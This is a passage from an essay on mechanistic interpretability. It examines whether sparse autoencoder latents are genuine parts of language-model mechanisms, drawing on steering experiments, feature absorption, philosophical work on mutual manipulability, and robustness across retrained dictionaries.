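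This is better evidence than the steering of the bridge latent, though less striking, because zero is a normal value for a latent and the second prompt tests whether the effect disappears where it should. The researchers admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, and that for some other prompts the same method revealed no interesting intermediate steps. They also found that a latent's activation is a poor guide to how much it matters. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt about Sacramento, and in the two prompts they analysed most fully, the correlation between a latent's activation and the effect of ablating it was only 0.12.

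Large pushes also magnify the interference between overlapping directions. The latents nearest to the bridge latent include ones for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco. Suppose the Alcatraz and bridge latents have an inner product of 0.2. Turning the bridge latent up to its usual maximum then raises the reading for Alcatraz by a fifth of that maximum, while turning it up to ten times the maximum raises the reading by twice the maximum. So although the change to the activations follows a single direction, its effects may not be limited to the bridge latent.

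Long answers add another complication because a language model's output becomes part of its input as it writes. Once a steered model has mentioned the bridge, that mention encourages more text about it. The model can also reject what it has written. When Templeton and colleagues set a latent related to hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, the output alternated between racist abuse and condemnation of that abuse. Measuring only the effect on the next word, as they did with "Sacramento", avoids this problem.

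### How specific the evidence is

Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to score about a thousand pieces of text that activated the bridge latent, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match with the label. Strong activations scored well, but weak ones often occurred on other landmarks or unrelated text. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on an online forum, points out that, by Anthropic's own measure, the median text that activates the latent is irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues reply, in effect, that very weak activations probably mean little and that the strongest ones affect behaviour most. If they are right, the name "Golden Gate Bridge" describes only the latent's strongest activations.

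They found it harder to measure whether a latent is reliably active when its property is present, and the Wikipedia sentences were only a basic check. They also did not steer a random sample of latents and count how often the effect matched the label, so a reader can't tell whether the bridge latent is typical.

Steering can also succeed with directions that no autoencoder found. Templeton and colleagues took seven cases in which steering with a latent had worked and built a simpler steering direction for each. They averaged the activations on one or two texts that contained the concept, and subtracted the average for texts that didn't. The simpler direction steered about as well as the latent in two cases and failed to steer usefully in the other five. This result favours the latents only weakly, because the researchers chose cases in which the latents were already known to work and judged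 the results by eye. They add that with more examples the simpler methods might do as well or better. The two cases in which the simpler direction matched the latent matter more for the question of parts. If a direction that no autoencoder produced can steer the model to the same effect, then steering alone can't show which of the two directions is a part.

### The same experiments on another model

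Outsiders cannot inspect Claude's internals, so *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeats the work on Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights are public. It uses existing autoencoders, one for each of the model's 32 layers, with about 32,000 latents per layer.

The basic results held up. A latent in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and it responded more strongly to sentences closer to the topic. The unsteered model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, and turning up the latent changed the drink to coffee. Turning it down removed coffee from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts.

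Other latents worked less well. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and prompted the model with a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". They fairly count this against the claim that autoencoders extract human concepts. But the latent passes the test of mutual manipulability rather well, since the letters "coff" activate it and suppressing it removes them from the output. The label misdescribes the latent's content, which leaves open whether the vehicle, the direction itself, is a part of the mechanism.

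Ronge and colleagues also looked at whether similar latents have different functions. Layer 18 has five latents whose labels mention coffee or cafés. For each one, they chose ten terms that fitted its label especially well, such as "WiFi" for the latent on café culture, and compared how strongly all five latents responded. The latent with the matching label responded most strongly for only two of the five lists. Since another language model wrote the labels, the problem might lie in the labels or in the latents, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

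The effect of steering was sensitive to its strength. The strengths here multiply a latent's direction, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's multiples of a maximum. With a tennis latent at strength 1, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at strength 2. A latent for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at strength 5, tea at 6, and faulty syntax at 8. A latent labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" led the model to name the American robin as an example of a bird at all three strengths tested.

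Some of these results may reflect the measurement more than the latents. Ronge and colleagues fixed the random seed and compared short sampled continuations. A weak push could raise the probability of "tennis" without making the model produce it, and still change the output from baseball to soccer. Measuring the probabilities would show whether this happened. The researchers also chose their examples to illustrate problems, so the study doesn't show how common they are.

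### Latents for reasoning

The top-down half is harder to establish when the property is abstract. A text either mentions a bridge or doesn't, but text that contains reasoning also tends to contain particular words, such as "therefore", and a latent might respond only to those words. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested this possibility in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026). They started with latents that were more active on reasoning than on ordinary text, in 22 configurations that varied the model family, the layer and the set of reasoning problems.

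They first inserted a few of the tokens associated with each latent into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45 and 90 per cent of the candidates, depending on the configuration. For the candidates that depended more on context, they had a language model search for counterexamples. It produced both texts without reasoning that activated the latent and paraphrases of reasoning that kept the meaning but suppressed the latent.

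In a small steering study, changing the latents made little difference to performance on the benchmarks tested. That is weaker evidence, because a benchmark score can miss changes in how a model reaches its answers. The results also cover only latents selected by comparing two kinds of text, and other latents may do better. Still, they show a gap in many earlier claims about abstract latents, which rested on examples that activated the latent and not on attempts to separate the property from its usual signs. The bridge latent does better by this standard, since it activates on Greek sentences and photographs, which share few surface cues with English sentences.

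### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

Some philosophers think that nobody can carry out the top-down half of the test, on networks or anything else. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, start from James Woodward's interventionism, the theory of causation on which Craver based the test. According to this theory, an experiment that changes A to learn whether A causes B must not affect B by any route that bypasses A. For example, a drug that lowers blood pressure and separately thins the blood can't reveal whether blood pressure affects clotting. An intervention that directly changes both variables is called *fat-handed*.

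Their example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when someone touches it. Certain cells release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To show that the folding affects one of these processes, someone must change the folding without changing the process by a separate route.
2. The folding consists of such processes, so it can't change unless at least one of them changes too.
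3. That accompanying change is not an effect of the folding, since a whole does not cause the behaviour of its own parts.
4. So any intervention that changes the folding also changes some part by a separate route, and is therefore fat-handed.

Taken strictly, then, the test implies that no mechanism has any components. One could avoid this by treating the relation between part and whole as a kind of causation, but most mechanists reject that. Baumgartner and Gebharter consider looser definitions of an intervention and conclude that, even on a workable definition, mutual manipulability by itself is not evidence that something is a component. They propose fat-handedness as additional evidence. If the whole and the candidate are mutually manipulable, and every intervention on the whole is fat-handed, the best explanation is that the candidate is part of the whole.

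This proposal doesn't help much with directions in activation space. Almost any change in what a network is doing shifts its activations along almost every direction, so nearly all directions would have the additional evidence in their favour.

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply that critics have misunderstood what happens in a top-down experiment. For example, when someone touches a roundworm on the head, it backs away. The touch is the mechanism's input and the backward movement is its output. The touch causes certain sensory neurons to fire, which causes the movement through further neurons and muscles. These are ordinary causes that come before their effects. The experimenter needs to intervene only on the input, not on the whole process. A component is relevant if it lies causally between the input and the output. Harinen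 (2014) had proposed a similar idea in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*.

The feature experiments fit this picture better than the original one. Information passes through the layers in one direction, from the prompt (the input) to the next word (the output), so a latent in the middle layer comes between them. Giving the model a sentence about the bridge intervenes on the input, and steering intervenes on the latent. Neither intervention is fat-handed in the way Baumgartner and Gebharter describe.

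Craver and colleagues also require the top-down and bottom-up experiments to match, and call their revised test "matched interlevel experiments". For latents, it seems reasonable to require that researchers set values that real inputs produce, and that these values affect the output for those same inputs. The Sacramento experiment comes close to meeting these requirements, unlike turning up the bridge latent to ten times its maximum in a conversation about something else.

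Even a matched experiment does not settle whether a feature is part of the network's mechanism. A direction halfway between the bridge latent and an unrelated latent at right angles to it also lies between input and output. A sentence that activates only the bridge latent moves the activations along this halfway direction by about 0.7 of the distance it moves them along the bridge direction, and a push along the halfway direction raises the bridge latent by about 0.7 of the push. Infinitely many other directions also lie between input and output. In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini make a related objection in general terms, arguing that the new test does not determine what is *not* a component and that the meaning of "causally between" is unclear.

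### Self-repair, and the difference between relevance and role

Even if researchers could settle which directions are parts, they would still need to know what each part does, and the size of its effect is a poor guide to that. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's *causal relevance*, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour, from its *causal role*, the operation it performs.

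In one of their examples, researchers suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, and the bird's song is disrupted at once. If they permanently destroy the same region, the song is impaired for a while and then recovers. The sudden intervention disturbs other circuits downstream, so its immediate effect is larger than the region's own contribution to singing.

The opposite error can occur with language models. When researchers remove an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), later components partly compensate for the loss, by different amounts on different inputs. This is called self-repair. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of the right word, and later components add 2 more than before once it is removed. The score then falls by only 1, and taking this fall as the head's contribution underestimates it by two thirds. If the compensation were complete,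 the head would appear irrelevant even though it adds 3 whenever it is present. The same could happen with latents, so a small effect of ablation does not show that a latent contributes nothing.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Position*, using the example of a model refusing harmful requests. If changing certain activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work on new kinds of attack.

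Hu and colleagues recommend finding a component's role by stating the operation it supposedly performs, then working out where its effects should appear and what should stay the same. The addition latent comes closest to this among the steered latents. If it makes the later layers treat a function as addition, steering it should change the answer for 1 and 2 from 2 to 3, which it did. Steering it should also change the answer for 3 and 4 from 12 to 7, which would not happen if the latent merely favoured the answer "3".

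The steering results fit at least two roles for the bridge latent. It might record that the text is about the bridge, which later layers can use as the text requires, or it might only make words about the bridge more likely. To tell these apart, an experimenter could give the model a passage that describes the bridge without naming it, ask which two places the bridge connects, and ablate the latent. If the latent records the topic, the model should become worse at answering. If it only makes words about the bridge more likely, the model should still answer correctly but mention the bridge less often elsewhere. Self-repair could hide either effect, so the experimenter would also have to check whether other latents for the bridge become more influential after the ablation.

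## A spelling feature that stays silent when its property is present

It is hard to check whether the bridge latent is active every time it should be, because a text can be more or less about the Golden Gate Bridge. Whether a word starts with S is clear-cut, so Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested latents on spelling in *A is for Absorption*. They found latents that seem to detect a first letter but don't activate on certain words starting with that letter, because more specific latents activate instead. They call this *feature absorption*.

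### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that contained examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and ended with a new word, whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activations at the new word and trained a probe for each letter. Then they searched published sparse autoencoders for the latent that best matched each probe.

In layer 3, latent 6510 seemed to detect words beginning with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the words that activate the latent start with S) and recall (how many S words activate it), was 0.81, where a perfect detector scores 1. But the latent did not activate on "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead.

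To find which latents mattered for the answer, the researchers ablated them one at a time and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this margin by more than 6, which makes S about 400 times less likely relative to a typical wrong letter. Ablating any other latent changed the margin by well under 0.5.

This could just mean that the model can't spell a word it no longer recognizes. To test this, the researchers deleted the S probe's direction from latent 1085's direction and repeated the ablation. This removed everything the latent contributes except its S component, and the effect disappeared.

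The S component is a small part of latent 1085. The latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S direction, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But by the researchers' comparison, latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on words that activate it, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

### Why training favours absorption

"Short" always starts with S, so a dictionary that represents the word and its first letter separately needs two active latents for it. One is enough if the latent for "short" also includes the S direction. Chanin and colleagues prove that this lowers the training loss in a simple case.

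Let w₁ and w₂ be directions of length one at right angles. Feature 1 ("starts with S") can occur alone, but feature 2 ("short") occurs only with feature 1. Both have value 1 when active, so the activations h are 0, w₁ or w₁ + w₂. Consider a dictionary with two latents and no constant terms, and let δ be a number from 0 to 1. The encoder computes

z₁ = ReLU((w₁ − δw₂) · h) and z₂ = ReLU(w₂ · h),

and the decoder directions are d₁ = w₁ and d₂ = w₂ + δw₁. At δ = 0, each latent matches one feature. At δ = 1, absorption is complete.

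| Activations h | z₁ | z₂ | Reconstruction z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| w₁ | 1 | 0 | w₁ |
| w₁ + w₂ | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)w₁ + w₂ + δw₁ = w₁ + w₂ |

The reconstruction is exact for every δ. If feature 1 occurs alone with probability p₁₀ and both features occur with probability p₁₁, the average sum of the latents is

p₁₀ + p₁₁(2 − δ).

The sparsity penalty is proportional to this sum, so it falls steadily as δ rises. The reconstruction error does not increase with δ, so raising δ lowers the total training loss. At δ = 1, the first latent is silent whenever the second is active.

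Shi and colleagues point out that the proof lets the decoder directions vary in length, whereas experimenters usually fix it. Fixing the length changes the numbers but not the conclusion. If d₂ has length one, z₂ must grow to √(1 + δ²) on the joint input. As δ goes from 0 to 1, the sum of the latents on that input then falls from 2 to about 1.41 instead of to 1.

They also note that the proof compares only dictionaries within this family, so the best dictionary overall might not absorb anything. Chanin and colleagues' toy experiments partly address this limitation. They trained a dictionary of four latents on four features at right angles. The dictionary recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but learned the absorbing solution when one occurred only together with another.

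Absorption can also be partial. In one experiment, where the strength of the general feature varied, its latent had a value of 1 when that feature was active alone and 0.22 when both features were fully active. In another, where the specific feature occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the general latent dropped only to 0.67 when both were active. Absorption may therefore be especially severe for spelling, since a word always has the same first letter, while many other properties go together less strictly.

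Absorption doesn't require superposition, because the directions in the proof don't overlap. It is a fault in the dictionary, and finding it in a trained model is not evidence that the model's own operations are integrated.

### The latent, the direction or a group of latents

If a prompt contains a word that starts with D but leaves latent 6510 at zero, replacing that word with "short" changes the model's answer from D to S, but the latent stays at zero. Changing the phenomenon does not change the supposed part, so the latent fails the top-down half of mutual manipulability. Ablating the latent on "short" also has no effect, because it is already at zero.

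Latent 6510 would satisfy Craver's original wording, which requires only that *some* intervention on the phenomenon changes the part, because many other S words do activate it. It fails the revised test, which requires the experiments to match. The claim that latent 6510 carries the first letter of S words applies to "short" as well.

The S direction passes the test that the latent fails. The probe correctly identifies the letter from "short", so changing the word changes the reading along that direction. The ablation and its control show that the model's answer depends on the component along that direction.

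A latent can have the right direction and still stay silent when its feature is present, because its direction comes from the decoder and its activity from the encoder. In the proof, d₁ equals w₁ for every δ, so the first latent's direction is always right, but its encoder changes from detecting feature 1 to detecting feature 1 only when feature 2 is absent. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) warns that a score based on matching directions can't reveal this failure. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal in which 22 features had a closely matching direction in the dictionary. In a well-trained dictionary, the latents for two of these features were silent whenever the feature was present, and in a degraded dictionary this happened for up to 17.

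The evidence would count more strongly against the idea that features are parts if deleting the S component from latent 1085 had left the effect of the ablation intact. The model would then have been getting the letter from something about the word other than the S direction.

One might instead say that the part is a group of latents, made up of 6510, 1085 and all the others that carry some of the S direction. Ablating one member of such a group can understate what the group does, as *Many Are My Names* (2026) notes, because the other members may still carry the information. But the group is not really an alternative to the direction. Write p for the S direction. The reading of the reconstructed activations along p is

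p · ĥ = z₁(p · d₁) + z₂(p · d₂) + … + a constant.

So if we multiply each latent's activity by its overlap with p and add the results across the group, we get the reading along p, apart from the constant and the dictionary's reconstruction error. The group is a longer description of one direction, and which latents it contains depends on which dictionary someone trained.

The group also makes the network look more integrated than it is. Latent 1085 has probably absorbed other properties of "short" besides its first letter, so ablating it removes all of them at once. But the control experiment separated the S component from the rest. The dictionary combined these properties, and an experimenter can separate them by working with directions.

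The direction is therefore the best candidate of the three, but these experiments don't show that it is a part. The researchers found it by training a probe on the right answers, and nearby directions would classify the words almost as well. They also didn't show which components use the direction to produce the letter S, so they haven't localized any operation.

Another of their experiments shows a practical problem with relying on latents. They tried to change the model's answer by setting the latent for the correct letter to zero and raising the latent for another letter to its usual level. This often worked with the best dictionaries, in layers 7 to 9, but it changed the answer completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because setting a letter's latent to zero doesn't remove the information about that letter when another latent also carries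 it.

### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues counted a word as a case of absorption if the probe classified its letter correctly, all the main latents for that letter were silent, and one other latent clearly replaced them. The replacement needed an inner product with the probe above 0.025 and an ablation effect at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent. They divided the number of cases by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

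They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including ones they trained on two other models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35. The rates were higher in dictionaries that had more latents or used fewer of them at once.

These rates are rough. The researchers set the thresholds by inspecting examples, although they say that a required lead anywhere between 0.5 and 3.0 would work as well. The count is probably too low because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents take over together. But Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has estimated how often it wrongly counts a case as absorption.

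The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By about layer 18, the model has copied the letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where it produces the answer. Ablating a latent at the word then has little effect, whether or not the dictionary has absorbed the letter. One could instead measure how much each latent contributes along the probe direction. This works in every layer but doesn't show that the model uses the contribution. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses such a measure and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

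### Nested dictionaries and other repairs

The best-known fix comes from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), who train several nested dictionaries in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activations on their own, as do the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. A small dictionary has too few latents to give every word its own, so it needs its S latent to be active on "short". The larger dictionaries can add a latent for "short", but the S latent can't go silent without making the smaller dictionary's reconstruction worse.

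The two-latent example shows how this changes the incentive. Suppose the first latent must also reconstruct the activations alone. On the input w₁ + w₂ it produces (1 − δ)w₁, which leaves a squared error of 1 + δ². If λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty, the part of the total loss that depends on δ is

p₁₁(δ² − λδ).

This is lowest at δ = λ/2 when λ is below 2, whereas without nesting it is lowest at δ = 1. A light penalty therefore leaves only a little absorption.

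Bussmann and colleagues compared nested dictionaries with ordinary ones of the same size on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. These are the results with an average of 40 active latents per token:

| | Ordinary | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50 per cent longer. They also found an example outside spelling, in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. A nested dictionary with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a latent for female names that still activated on "Lily".

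Results from 2026 broadly confirm both the benefit and the drawback of nested dictionaries. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested five kinds of dictionary on artificial data with known features. The nested ones had the best latents but reconstructed the data poorly. When few latents could be active at once, many of theirs were never active. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that nested dictionaries had the least absorption but lost some reconstruction quality.

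Jin and colleagues propose a different repair, a penalty on pairs of latents with similar directions. They compute it over a whole batch of inputs, and it raises the training loss when one concept is divided between two latents. Their method produced the least absorption of those that preserved reconstruction. Their proof that the penalty discourages absorption depends on a condition that held for 88.1 per cent of the absorption pairs they checked.

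Some of the other evidence for nested dictionaries has weakened. Bussmann and colleagues also reported large gains on two benchmarks that ablate latents and measure the effect on probes. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that scores on both can fall as a dictionary trains, and recommended against using them. These findings don't affect the improvement in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05, but nobody has checked the absorption measure in the same way.

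Nesting may also introduce its own error. Shi and colleagues describe how dictionaries with too few latents merge features that tend to occur together, and a nested dictionary contains small dictionaries by design. In the two-latent example, tilting the first latent's direction slightly towards w₂ can reduce its error on w₁ + w₂, but the direction would then be wrong even though the latent would be active on all the right words.

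Even a successful repair would be little evidence of how the model is organized. As Shi and colleagues note, nesting imposes a hierarchy of general and specific latents in advance and does not show that the model uses one. An S latent that responds to "short" would pass the test that latent 6510 failed, but only because it now follows a direction that had already passed it.

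## Retraining the dictionary and the test of robustness

A nested dictionary and an ordinary one describe the same activations with different latents, so the differences must come from how the dictionaries were trained. Researchers therefore need to test a latent for robustness, by checking whether it appears again under another training method, before they treat it as part of the model.

### What independent detection requires

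Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) gives four marks that distinguish a real component from a useful fiction. A real component has a stable cluster of properties, independent methods can detect it, researchers can use it to intervene on other things, and it is plausible given what they already know about the system. The steering experiments mainly concern intervention, and pushing a latent to ten times its usual maximum does badly on plausibility. Retraining a dictionary tests stability and independent detection.

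In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver argues that a model can reproduce a behaviour without explaining it. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. Craver calls a model "how-possibly" if it describes parts that might produce a behaviour. A dictionary that rebuilds a network's activations is a how-possibly model until there is evidence that its latents correspond to something in the network.

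Agreement between methods can supply such evidence. The classic case is the physicist Jean Perrin's argument for atoms. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* recounts that the philosopher Wesley Salmon thought it would be miraculous for several ways of measuring Avogadro's number to agree if matter were not made of atoms and molecules.

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, gives the arithmetic behind this for independent derivations of a result, and it carries over to methods of detection. If each of m independent methods has a probability p of reporting something that isn't there, they all do so with probability pᵐ. For three methods that each err one time in ten, this is one in a thousand. But suppose there is also a probability s that the methods share a flaw that misleads all of them. The probability that they are all wrong is then

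s + (1 − s)pᵐ,

which never falls below s, however many methods one adds. Wimsatt calls agreement that rests on a mistaken assumption of independence "illusory robustness".

Galileo's critics could have raised this problem about telescopes. Corfield notes in *Mathematical Robustness* (2008) that the robustness of Jupiter's moons was still in dispute when Galileo showed them to leading astronomers. A second telescope of the same design would have done little to settle the dispute, because a flaw in the design could produce the same spots in both.

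In a similar case in interpretability, one group matched latents between dictionaries for neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 and reported good agreement. Google DeepMind, which had trained the dictionaries, told Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) that all the dictionaries had started from the same random weights. The agreement therefore probably depended in part on the shared starting point.

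### The same method with a new seed

An SAE starts training from random weights that depend on a number called the seed. The simplest test of a dictionary is to train the SAE again with a different seed and compare the two dictionaries.

Early results were encouraging. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of equal size for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with 768-dimensional activations. It found that 94 per cent of the latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

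Paulo and Belrose got much lower figures. They trained two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same text in the same order but different random seeds. They paired the latents one to one to maximize the average similarity, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 per cent qualified. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Even when they compared nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

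Much of the gap between these results and the 94 per cent figure probably comes from the size and type of the dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they added latents. Agreement was higher for dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty, like those in the GPT-2 study, than for TopK dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of the largest latents.

Some of the latents without a counterpart are interpretable. One responded to definite articles and other common words in legal and formal text, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1 for predicting when the latent was active. The latent it was paired with in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.27 with it and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A researcher who trained only the second dictionary might never have known about the first latent.

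The threshold of 0.7 is also more lenient than it may seem. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so a latent halfway between two perpendicular latents counts as a match for both. Chance matches are still unlikely, since random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.04.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment with 96 seeds. They used layer 7 of GPT-2 and dictionaries of 16,384 latents, and estimated for each latent how often a similar one appeared in the other dictionaries. They called a latent stable if this happened at least 95 per cent of the time and unstable if it happened at most 5 per cent of the time. The main experiment used TopK dictionaries with 64 active latents per token, and they trained other types for comparison:

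| How the dictionary enforces sparsity | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Fixed number active (TopK) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Fixed number active (TopK) | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| Learned threshold for each latent | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The most stable dictionary in the table also rebuilds the activations least accurately. Stability across seeds therefore does not show that a dictionary is correct, since a method that returned the same wrong directions every time would be perfectly stable. Longer training reduced the instability only up to a point, and after ten billion tokens about 8 per cent of the latents in the main setting were still unstable.

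The researchers removed some stable latents from the reconstruction in one run and some unstable latents in another. They removed four times as many unstable latents, because these are active less often, but removing the stable ones still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents.

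As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents collapsed, which shows that agreement between seeds depends at least partly on the model. Descriptions of the random network's latents could still score well, so a convincing description is weaker evidence than stability. However, the control can't rule out that a stable latent reflects a pattern in the text that the trained model preserves but doesn't use.

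### Larger and smaller dictionaries

A dictionary trained by the same method but with more latents often has several narrower latents where a smaller one has a single latent. Researchers call this feature splitting. For example, a small dictionary may have one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger one has separate latents for base64 letters, base64 digits and ordinary text encoded in base64.

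A larger dictionary can capture information that a smaller one misses, as well as splitting the smaller one's latents into finer ones. Leask and colleagues showed this by inserting latents from a dictionary of 1,536 into one of 768. Latents that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstruction. One was for the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Inserting all such latents reduced the reconstruction error by almost 10 per cent.

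Larger dictionaries have a different problem, because the sparsity penalty favours latents that combine features, even if the network treats those features separately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions. A dictionary of six latents needs two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary of nine can have a latent for every combination, so it needs only one. If both features have value 1, the sum of the active latents falls from 2 to √2 (about 1.41), the same reduction that absorption can achieve.

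The usual matching rule can't detect this change. The "blue square" direction has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", so it counts as a match for either.

Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It reconstructed 49,152 directions from a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents", using about four for each direction, and explained 55 per cent of the variance. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time.

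By a rough calculation, the best four out of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5 per cent of a random direction in 768 dimensions. The meta-SAE's directions were trained, which gives them an advantage over random ones, but the 55 per cent of variance they explained still indicates a great deal of shared structure. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a 3,072-latent dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained directly on the model's activations. But 45 per cent of the variance remains unexplained, so the larger dictionary can't be described as only combinations of a few thousand simpler features.

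The "Einstein" latent could still be part of the mechanism even though it decomposes into smaller latents, just as an enzyme is part of fermentation even though it consists of amino acids. If the model's later layers respond to Einstein in a way that they don't respond to scientists, Germans and famous people separately, the latent may correspond to a real component made of smaller ones. If they don't, it is only a convenient summary of directions that the model uses one by one. Comparing dictionaries can't show which is true, because it doesn't measure how later layers respond.

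### Comparing dictionaries with other methods

Two seeds share almost every source of error, including the training text, the assumption that activations are sums of directions, and the reward for sparsity. Methods that differ in at least some of these provide a stronger test. Shi and colleagues sort the available methods into four families, which overlap with an ordinary SAE to different degrees:

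| Comparison with an SAE | What the method fits | Errors it could share with the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Another seed | The same activations | All except those due to the starting weights |
| A probe or an average over labelled examples | Activations, with labels chosen by the researcher | Accidental correlations in the text |
| A transcoder | A layer's output, predicted from its input | The reward for sparsity and the choice of text |
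| A decomposition of the weights | The trained weights | Fewer, since it need not assume that sparse activations reveal the parts |

A transcoder resembles an SAE but is trained to predict a layer's output from its input, so its latents have to help reproduce the layer's computation. It is still rewarded for sparsity, so it could merge blue and square for the same reason.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compared SAEs with averages over labelled examples. They used a task for which earlier researchers had traced the computation in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Each prompt has three attributes: the name that is the right answer, the name that occurs twice, and which name comes first. For each value of an attribute,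 they averaged the activations over prompts with that value and subtracted the average over all prompts. This gives a direction for "the answer is Mary" without a random starting point or a sparsity penalty.

They then used these directions to change one attribute inside the model, and checked whether it made the same prediction as when they inserted activations from a prompt with that attribute changed. The labelled directions worked well. SAEs with a simple sparsity penalty did markedly worse when each edit could change only two latents, but newer types of SAE trained on the same kind of sentence came close to the labelled directions.

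This is the sort of agreement that robustness requires, but the comparison deliberately allowed the two methods to use different directions. It therefore shows that both can change the same attribute, but not that both found the same part. A better match in editing could also come from several latents that together make up the labelled direction. Chanin and colleagues' probe for the letter S had a similar relation to latent 6510, with a cosine of roughly 0.6, below the usual threshold for a match.

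The two methods clearly disagreed about one attention head. The head receives information about both names in the prompt, and ablating the information about either name changed the model's preference for the right answer. The SAEs found latents for up to 85 per cent of names when they were the right answer, but for at most 10 per cent when they were the repeated name. The activations for the right answer were slightly stronger, and when Makelov and colleagues artificially weakened them, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. So a feature can matter to the model and still be missing from SAE dictionaries trained with many different settings.

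The dictionaries also made the opposite error. They split the order of the two names, a single either-or attribute, into ten or more latents, each active on a small group of sentences with no clear common meaning. The latents from different seeds, and even different training sets, resembled each other more than chance would predict. The researchers caution that the split may be part of the best sparse description of the activations. But if order is one variable in the model's computation, as the earlier analysis suggests, then agreement between seeds here supports the wrong number of parts.

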